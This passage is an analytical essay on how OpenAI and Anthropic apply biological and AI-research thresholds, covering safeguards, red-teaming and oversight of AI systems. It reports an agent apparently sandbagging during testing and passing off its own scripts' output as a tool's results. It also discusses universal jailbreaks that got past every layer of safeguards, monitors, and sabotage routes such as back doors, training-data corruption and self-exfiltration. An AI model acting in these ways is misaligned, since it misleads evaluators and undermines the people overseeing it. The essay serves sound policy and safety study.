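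Partway through testing, the agent began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of doing its usual long research, and it scored below o3 on two other exams. In another task, it failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated it close to a subject-matter expert on knowledge and troubleshooting, and weaker on tasks that required it to operate tools. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste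 months of work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, and it is debatable whether a graduate student counts as one, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the model meets the threshold.

To assess the Critical threshold, experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model could help design a new weapon. The model could summarise the published literature well, but the experts found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of its conversations Critical.

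### The trial with novices

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices. A vendor recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology, who spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent. Each then took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long questions about either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use search engines but no AI model in one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent in the other.

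Participants averaged 44.7% on abrin without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the groups are treated as independent, the published margins of error are consistent with a true effect on abrin scores anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

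A more basic difficulty is that the trial measured what novices could get out of a model with safeguards. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the trial as a test of its safeguards. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from Claude for its own uplift trial, but OpenAI's system card contains no comparable trial of an agent without them. That kind of trial was the most likely to provide definitive evidence, so its absence from the card helps explain why OpenAI had none.

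### Why similar scores led to a different label

OpenAI justified the change by arguing that recent gains across several models might each seem minor but can together carry a model across the threshold. This is sensible, because a company that only compares each new model with the previous one may never find a step large enough to worry about, however far it has moved in total. Because o3 was already just below the threshold, a small improvement was enough to cross it.

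The same argument could have justified treating o3 as High. OpenAI had already described its models as on the cusp of that level when it released deep research, before o3. OpenAI had no default like Anthropic's for doubtful cases, so it could choose which of these small steps to act on.

Two things had changed by July. The agent was skilled at gathering information from many sources, which SecureBio had noticed and the exams mostly did not measure, and OpenAI now had the safeguards. It had worked on biological protections for more than a year, and in April it was still increasing that work. Applying the label to o3 in April might have forced OpenAI to delay the model, but by July it could apply the label without delaying a launch.

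OpenAI has not said that this affected its timing, which the agent's new abilities may fully explain. But events happened in the same order as at Anthropic, and OpenAI also never had to hold back a finished product because its safeguards weren't ready.

### The safeguards

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need to question a model persistently over weeks or months. Its main concern was the novice described in its threshold, but it also planned for experts who might use the model to make or modify known threats. It sorted biological content into three classes:

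- help that is specific to weapons and has almost no legitimate use;
- detailed help with designing, growing or modifying agents that replicate themselves, which vaccine researchers may need as well;
- general scientific explanation.

The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests in the first class and to avoid detailed, usable answers in the second. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On risky prompts that resembled ordinary traffic, the rates were 96.9% for the agent and 90.5% for o4-mini.

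Two automated checks then cover everything users send to the agent, its exchanges with outside tools, and its final answers. A fast classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which classifies it further and determines whether the user may see it. The classifier caught 96% of biological content in a sample resembling real traffic. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard set, which included attacks that had beaten an earlier version. OpenAI tuned the system to miss as little as possible and accepted many false alarms. About a quarter of the classifier's flags were wrong, as were about a third of the reasoning model's.

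The failure rates of the two layers can't reliably be multiplied. The training fails on 12% of hard prompts and the monitor misses 16% of dangerous answers, so only about 2% would get through both if the layers failed independently. But an attacker who has found a way to mislead one model may be close to misleading another. The two tests also used different material.

For account enforcement, software and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI can ban them, try to stop them from returning under other names and, in extreme cases, inform the police. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of traffic from its hired attackers through it. The process flagged every attacker active on those days for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but someone who spread the same questions over several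 months and accounts would be harder to catch, and OpenAI gave no figures for that case.

OpenAI also set up a team to fix weaknesses after launch. The team learns of them from social media, OpenAI's own traffic, and a bounty programme for people who find universal jailbreaks.

When the agent launched, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme for researchers who need the detailed answers that the agent withholds. The programme would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the agent, which would still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI planned to consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use.

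The last safeguard is security for the model weights. OpenAI listed restricted access, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring, and internal teams that look for intruders and for threats from staff. It gave no figures or test results for these measures.

### What testers found before the launch

OpenAI hired 16 testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack an early version of the full system. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, the company either fixed the problem before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Another 25 submissions were complaints that the agent had refused harmless questions.

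OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, see the policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker could not see. The institute worked through four rounds of attack and repair, starting with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would send the updated system back for more testing. It also gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access.

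FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three weaknesses that let it bypass some of the defences but not all, and warned that the system relied too heavily on one form of monitoring. But it judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

These testers clearly made the product safer. We can't tell from their work how long a skilled attacker would need to find an eighth universal attack, because OpenAI published how many vulnerabilities it had fixed but not how much effort it would take to find a new one. Anthropic's public challenge had limits, but it did measure that effort.

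### How much outsiders could check

When OpenAI released o3, it argued that the model was not capable enough to need High safeguards, and a sceptical reader could at least check the capability test results. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that the safeguards would work, which is much harder to verify from outside. The Safety Advisory Group approved the launch using the full argument in an internal Safeguards Report, while the public received a summary. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, since they could help an attacker. But readers must rely mostly on the company's own account of how well its protections work and its summaries of what the outside testers concluded.

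This is most serious for security, because the monitors and bans don't work on stolen weights. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the safeguards associated with High, but it did not say explicitly that it had met the framework's security standard, or how it had checked. It gave critics much less to examine than Anthropic, which had published enough about its own security for them to object to what it left out.

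OpenAI also overstated its case when it claimed that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. Later in the same document, it accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch, but argued that this would be difficult, that bans would discourage people from trying, and that it could respond quickly. This later position is far more believable. OpenAI's report of complete coverage also deserves some caution, because Anthropic was wrong for eleven months about where its own classifiers were blocking anything.

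OpenAI's staff defended the decision mainly by arguing that the danger was real. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who thought that in 2024 models might have merely repeated what a search engine could find, but that they no longer did. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, which an unguarded agent could reduce. This argument strongly supports having safeguards but provides little evidence about whether these particular ones were good enough.

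The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological dangers, was more positive about the safeguards. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, and bringing in outside testers. Teran also approved of OpenAI's plans for continuous monitoring and its work with biodefence researchers. But the article leaves open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet people for trusted access, and how quickly it would catch someone misusing the model. The criticism rests largely on these points. The two assessments are compatible because OpenAI disclosed more than most developers did, but still too little for an outsider to confirm that the safeguards were sufficient.

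### What GPT-5 added

OpenAI gave a different reason for its second decision, to treat gpt-5-thinking as High. In the GPT-5 system card, it wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, the same phrase it had used for o3. It was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable.

The test results support this description. SecureBio gave the model several sets of difficult questions and compared it with o3 and with human experts, who answered questions matched to their specialities.

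| SecureBio exam | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-class biology | Not reported | 44.1% | 47.6% |

The new model scored slightly below o3 on three exams and slightly above it on one. SecureBio found similar results on longer tasks. On a task that involved designing DNA for virology work, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these longer tasks.

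OpenAI had also built a harder exam, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists documented 52 protocols that they had used in the laboratory, changed any that had been published so that a model could not look them up, and wrote three questions about errors in each. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3 on this exam. o3 still scored highest on the older multiple-choice exam about hands-on knowledge.

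If gpt-5-thinking belonged at High, it is hard to see why o3 did not. OpenAI could have cited o3 as a precedent and released the new model without the label. Its choice of the stronger protections is a good sign of caution, and a better one than its decision about ChatGPT agent. But the choice also took little extra effort, because OpenAI had launched the same safeguards three weeks earlier, and keeping one system for all its leading models was probably simpler than removing it and bringing it back later.

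Much of OpenAI's safety argument for GPT-5 came from its earlier work on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reused its analysis of how an attack might happen and its three classes of content. It used the same monitoring models without retesting them. It also cited the novice trial as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information, although the participants in that trial had used ChatGPT agent.

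The main new problem was the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI had never offered a model it treated as High through the API. If a dangerous request arrives through another company's app, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or one of the app's users is responsible. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user. OpenAI could hold back answers to a flagged user until its monitors had checked them, ban that user, or cut off a developer who, after repeated harmful requests, refused to use the identifier. It could also ask developers for proof of identity. For customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI from keeping their data, it screened the answers without storing them.

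OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models to give as much help as they safely could, for example by explaining a topic in general terms without the dangerous details. It had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse. On the PhD testers' difficult prompts, gpt-5-thinking answered safely 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3.

There was more outside testing this time:

- Nineteen testers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the model through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of these produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for a weapon, and it concluded that its monitor would have blocked them.
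- Participants on Gray Swan's public testing platform made 28,367 attempts, of which 277, or about 1%, led to reports of a successful jailbreak. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. Its monitor would have blocked 58, and it put the other two down to errors in grading.
- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the model. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the whole system, though that attack made the answers much worse.
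- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer.

When OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on launch day, it was still patching the institute's jailbreak, which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI argued that anyone who developed the attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. It also planned to deal with some of FAR.AI's findings after the release. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had reported patching all the universal attacks the institute found. Launching GPT-5 before fixing the jailbreak may have been reasonable, but it is the clearest sign in either case that OpenAI thinks safeguards can "sufficiently minimize" a risk even when a known attack still gets past them.

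### Later models

OpenAI kept the High biological classification for its later leading models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry, including the smallest and cheapest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the largest version refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, with the help of both training and outside filters. OpenAI seems to have been better at avoiding needless refusals than at catching dangerous requests.

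OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, still describes the High classification as precautionary. By then the company had threshold scores on four exams that would indicate High capability. Astra passed three of them when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which it does to avoid underestimating a model that declines to respond. On the fourth, which uses faulty published protocols, Astra scored 45%, below the threshold of 54%. By the same thresholds, gpt-5-thinking would have failed at least two of the four exams in 2025, which confirms how early OpenAI applied the label.

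OpenAI thinks two of the exams Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative. It hopes to learn more from studies of whether models help people with real laboratory work, and wrote that these "may ultimately change this conclusion". In the meantime, it has kept the High safeguards. It also ran four tests for Critical biological capability, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had neither confirmed that its models had crossed the High threshold nor withdrawn the protections.

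## How thresholds for automated AI research differ from biological ones

The biological thresholds of 2025 concern what someone outside the company could do with a model, but a model that crosses a research-automation threshold can be dangerous even if no one outside the company uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore attached different protections to the two kinds of threshold, and they must look for different signs that a model has crossed each.

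### The definitions and their protections

Anthropic had two levels for AI research and development (R&D), AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has one threshold instead. In April 2025, OpenAI set High and Critical levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. In August 2026, it announced that it would revise its framework.

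| Threshold | What the AI can do | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 Security Standard; affirmative case |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states; probably an affirmative case |
| Anthropic, automated R&D (2026) | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Security research, logging of internal AI development, alignment assessments, in-house jailbreak testing, Risk Reports with outside review |
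| OpenAI, High | Match the effect of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards and security |

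AI R&D-4 did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the half of ASL-3 that includes the classifiers. Instead, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) and explained how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. As a quick check, Anthropic considered a model safely below both levels if it could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

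Under the more elaborate 2026 definition, a doubling counts only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and must think that the trend will probably bring even more acceleration. It can count a doubling that it has observed or one that it only expects.

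This definition has no counterpart to AI R&D-4, the 2025 threshold for a model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does. To cross the threshold in version 3.4, a model would have to replace the whole research staff or double the rate of progress. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers some of the systems that this change leaves out. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems that AI companies use themselves.

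Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Its safety roadmap sets out many of these plans, but Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic has made a firmer commitment to outside review. If it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and its public Risk Report omits information a safety researcher would need, it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments.

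The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer should be able to argue that neither teams backed by leading states nor its own insiders, including its chief executive, could misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers do not. It expects to meet its own recommendation for known biological weapons continuously, but for automated research it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, and offers no guarantee. Its plans at this threshold do not include a pause, though it remains free to choose one.

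OpenAI attaches even fewer requirements to its High level for self-improvement, listing only security controls. A model at High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI therefore requires more internal precautions for a model that can hack than for one that can do AI research. Another part of the framework narrows this difference because it allows OpenAI to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model can also carry out long series of actions without direction.

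Both companies set the same security requirement for their lower research threshold as for their lower biological one. Once that security was in place in 2025, a model that reached the lower research threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case, while OpenAI's rules for the research category would have required nothing new.

Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, but a Critical rating does not necessarily keep a model off the market. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time, for its cybersecurity skills, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards for its release.

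### What doubled progress means

Anthropic illustrates what it means by doubling the rate of progress with effective scale, a measure like the effective compute in its 2025 policy. Suppose computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so that effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. With the same figures, a full year at five times the normal pace, the speed in OpenAI's Critical level, would bring growth of about 59,000-fold.

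Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for automated AI research meant doubled progress in overall capabilities, because its earlier wording could also have meant doubled researcher productivity. Doubling productivity would achieve far less.

Part of the reason is that faster researchers don't give a company more chips. If computing power still grows 3-fold in the year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, rather than the usual 3 times, for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That requires three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

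Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much this matters with a simple economic model. The model treats labour and computing for experiments as equally important, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra assumes that algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so keeping up the pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's final estimate, described as very uncertain, is about 10 times as much labour.

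In the same model, doubled productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. Effective scale would then grow about 14-fold in the year instead of 9-fold, an exponential growth rate only about a fifth higher than normal.

OpenAI's High level is probably much easier to reach than Anthropic's current threshold, because OpenAI defines it by labour and not by overall progress. If a good assistant roughly doubles what each researcher gets done, a model could reach High while overall progress speeds up by only a fifth. Doubling the pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires, might take ten times the labour, and OpenAI's Critical level would take even more.

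### Five differences

| | Biological thresholds | Research-automation thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A user, or someone who steals the weights | The model, an insider, a thief, or a developer that moves faster than it can check |
| Whether it needs public release | Usually | No |
| What can reduce it | Refusals, classifiers, bans, vetting, weight security | Weight security, monitoring and isolation of internal AI, review of its work, slower development |
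| How developers detect a crossing | Tests and trials on one model | Tests on a model, and the pace of progress across several models |
| What the developer gains from the ability | Very little | Faster research |

The biological thresholds address deliberate misuse by people who lack expertise. Automated AI research could cause harm without anyone intending it, because dangerous abilities might emerge faster than staff can test for them. OpenAI gives this reason for its Critical level, at which its current oversight might be "insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic to investors, that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work.

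A company can use a model to automate AI research before releasing it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

Good security for model weights helps in both cases, but the other protections differ. Anthropic's chief executive makes much the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

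Protections of this second kind slow research down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was isolating code written by its models, cutting risky work off from the internet, and monitoring more of its training. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 2025 classifiers also used computing power, but they mostly inconvenienced customers.

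One of Anthropic's plans for automated research is a biological safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system for in-house jailbreak testing, which the company tested against its biological weapons classifiers and completed in October 2026. It belongs among these plans because faster research could bring other dangers sooner, but it does not help Anthropic supervise a model that works on AI.

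The ability to automate AI research is also harder to measure. A biological test may predict real danger poorly, but testers can give it to one model and compare the score with a threshold they set in advance. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) likewise reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

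Developers can ask their staff how much AI helps them, but the answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Measuring the pace of progress does not rely on opinions, but it requires comparing several models and estimating how fast progress would have been without AI. It also reveals a speed-up late, because the research behind a better model is already finished by the time that model can be measured.

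The last difference, which probably matters most for predicting what a company will do, is that Anthropic and OpenAI want AI that can do research, whereas they lose few sales by blocking help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold gain.

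A developer that trained its model to refuse AI research would lose much of what it built the model to do. It would also lose the model's help with safety. OpenAI, for example, wants to use its automated researcher to work on alignment.

### A model that helps train its successor

Suppose a developer uses its best model to choose training data, write code and grade answers for the next one. The classifiers of 2025 would do little here, for reasons that follow the work from one model to the next:

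1. The requests come from employees and other AI agents, through internal tools. Classifiers on customer traffic never see them.
2. If the developer also put the classifiers on internal traffic, they would look for dangerous biology and find ordinary programming. AI research is the model's assigned job, so there is no forbidden subject to block.
3. A misaligned model could do damage without writing anything that looks dangerous. It might leave a small flaw in a data filter or grade certain answers too generously, and each case would look like a normal mistake.
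4. Training on those data and grades changes the successor's behaviour. Classifiers that stop the successor from explaining how to grow a virus would leave that change in place.
5. The successor may then help to build and test the model after it. By that stage, AI may be producing much of the evidence that its own developer uses to judge safety. Anthropic recommends that developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated such evidence.

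Even a completely obedient model would be a problem for this kind of filter, because every request that speeds up research is legitimate and the danger comes from the speed of the whole effort. To remove that danger, the developer would have to decline some legitimate work.

Classifiers can still help if they monitor what a model does instead of what it talks about. In OpenAI's newer system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

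This should work better against a model that breaks into a computer system than against one that deliberately does slightly worse work, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its precautions would probably limit the harm from diffuse sandbagging, but such sabotage is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

### Hard cases

If a developer builds a model that can automate research and uses it only internally, the main hazard remains, but the developer avoids some of the scrutiny that comes with a launch.

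Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses such risks. It can keep using the model in the meantime, and if the pace of progress has doubled, those 30 days bring 60 days' worth of normal progress. OpenAI's framework also covers major agents that it uses only in-house, but at the High threshold it requires only the security controls for them.

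A gradual speed-up is harder to judge because no single model marks the point where the threshold is crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

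The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the recent acceleration as about 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which interpretation is right.

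OpenAI faced a similar doubt about biology with o3 and ChatGPT agent, but it could respond with little extra work by applying safeguards it had already built. In 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, it considers the research threshold met only if it determines that one of the two conditions holds. It can still act early because an expected doubling counts, and in November 2026 it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. The ability to act early is an advantage of the new wording, but outsiders cannot see enough of the forecast to assess it.

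A model could pass every research test while progress stays on its old trend. The tests may be tidier than real research, or a shortage of computing power for experiments may be holding progress back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. Progress might also have slowed without AI as discoveries became harder, and AI may already be doing a large share of the work needed to keep it steady.

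In 2025, Anthropic would have asked whether this model could do an entry-level researcher's job, regardless of the trend. Under version 3.4 of its framework, the model would meet the threshold only if it could replace the whole research staff. OpenAI could rate it High, or Critical if the company considered it a superhuman research scientist.

A steady trend offers some reassurance that new abilities will not arrive too fast for anyone to test. It offers little reassurance about sabotage, because a misaligned model with a large enough part in the research could sabotage it without speeding it up. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI is better suited to that risk. A threshold based only on full automation could miss a substantial speed-up that comes earlier, a possibility METR criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking.

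### Would OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level would be recognized only after years' worth of progress. The essay mainly criticizes the measure based on the speed of development, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. To meet it, a new generation of models must arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, development would cover 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The essay's estimate is roughly three years. It assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times normal and stays there, which is generous to OpenAI, since any earlier acceleration would add to the total.

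The amount of progress depends on how many months "several" means. Three months would bring 15 months of progress, which is still a lot. At Anthropic's doubled pace, six months would bring only a year's worth.

OpenAI has also not defined what counts as a new generation of models or explained how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent. The essay cites Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is one of the better-measured trends in AI, yet the estimate is uncertain by a factor of three. With that much uncertainty, even a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be hard to establish.

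One good reply is that OpenAI can also declare a model Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, without waiting for faster progress. The essay objects that this also comes too late, because the model would already be better than the best humans, and that OpenAI hasn't specified how to test for it. A better reply is that OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. It could therefore act before either indicator appears, but only if it makes the forecast and is willing to act on it.

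OpenAI's High level also provides an earlier warning. ailabwatch considers that level "not too high", because models below it are not frightening in this respect. By the time a model reached High, OpenAI intended to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical, but the only protections it lists for High are security controls. The essay is therefore right about the lagging indicator, but the larger problem is that OpenAI requires so little between High, which is equivalent to an assistant for every researcher, and Critical, which is a fivefold acceleration.

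The essay proposes a halt when METR's time horizon for the best models reaches two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. An independent body would make the decision. The essay estimated that models would reach this threshold in about two years if the time horizon kept doubling every three and a half months.

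This would be clearer than OpenAI's definition, and it would take the decision away from a company with a strong interest in continuing. But it would require reliable tests of tasks that take people two months, and METR is finding research abilities harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress would probably be reached sooner than OpenAI's, but the disagreement over 1.97 suggests even a doubling is difficult to confirm.

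## What Anthropic did as its research-automation threshold came near

Anthropic began practising for its research-automation threshold in 2025, before it thought any of its models had reached that threshold. Its policy at the time required an affirmative case for any model at AI R&D-4, the level at which AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote a trial version of this case, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the models it had deployed as of that summer, and called it "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations".

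Sabotage here means that a model, without a person directing it, uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It is relevant to a threshold about research ability because a model that does a researcher's job needs much of a researcher's access. Anthropic explains in its policy's change log that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from sabotage within the company and does not depend on stolen weights.

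The pilot report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and a review by METR. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the alignment tests of the Claude 4 models, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. No rule required any of this, so it is good evidence that Anthropic took the coming threshold seriously. It was also fairly easy, because the models were already on sale and no launch depended on the report's conclusion.

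### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In the system cards for its next two leading models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. In the same announcement, it conceded that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

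When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The reports would meet the AI R&D-4 standard whether or not the model had reached that threshold, so Anthropic's compliance would not depend on an uncertain judgement of the model's ability.

Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities was mixed. In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic wrote that the model could complete long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate everything that research requires. Anthropic's existing tests were saturating, and it hoped to develop new ones. It also cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR later criticised.

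In February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, which still applied, set a stricter test. It required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic may have believed that Opus 4.6 met this test too, but it did not say so in its announcement, where it also admitted that confidence was becoming harder to reach.

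### What the sabotage report argued

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is the nearest thing to the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would have required. Its central argument has four parts:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
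- It has limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out complex long-term plans, so monitoring would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

Anthropic then applied this argument to eight ways a model could cause lasting harm, including deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", as it had in the pilot.

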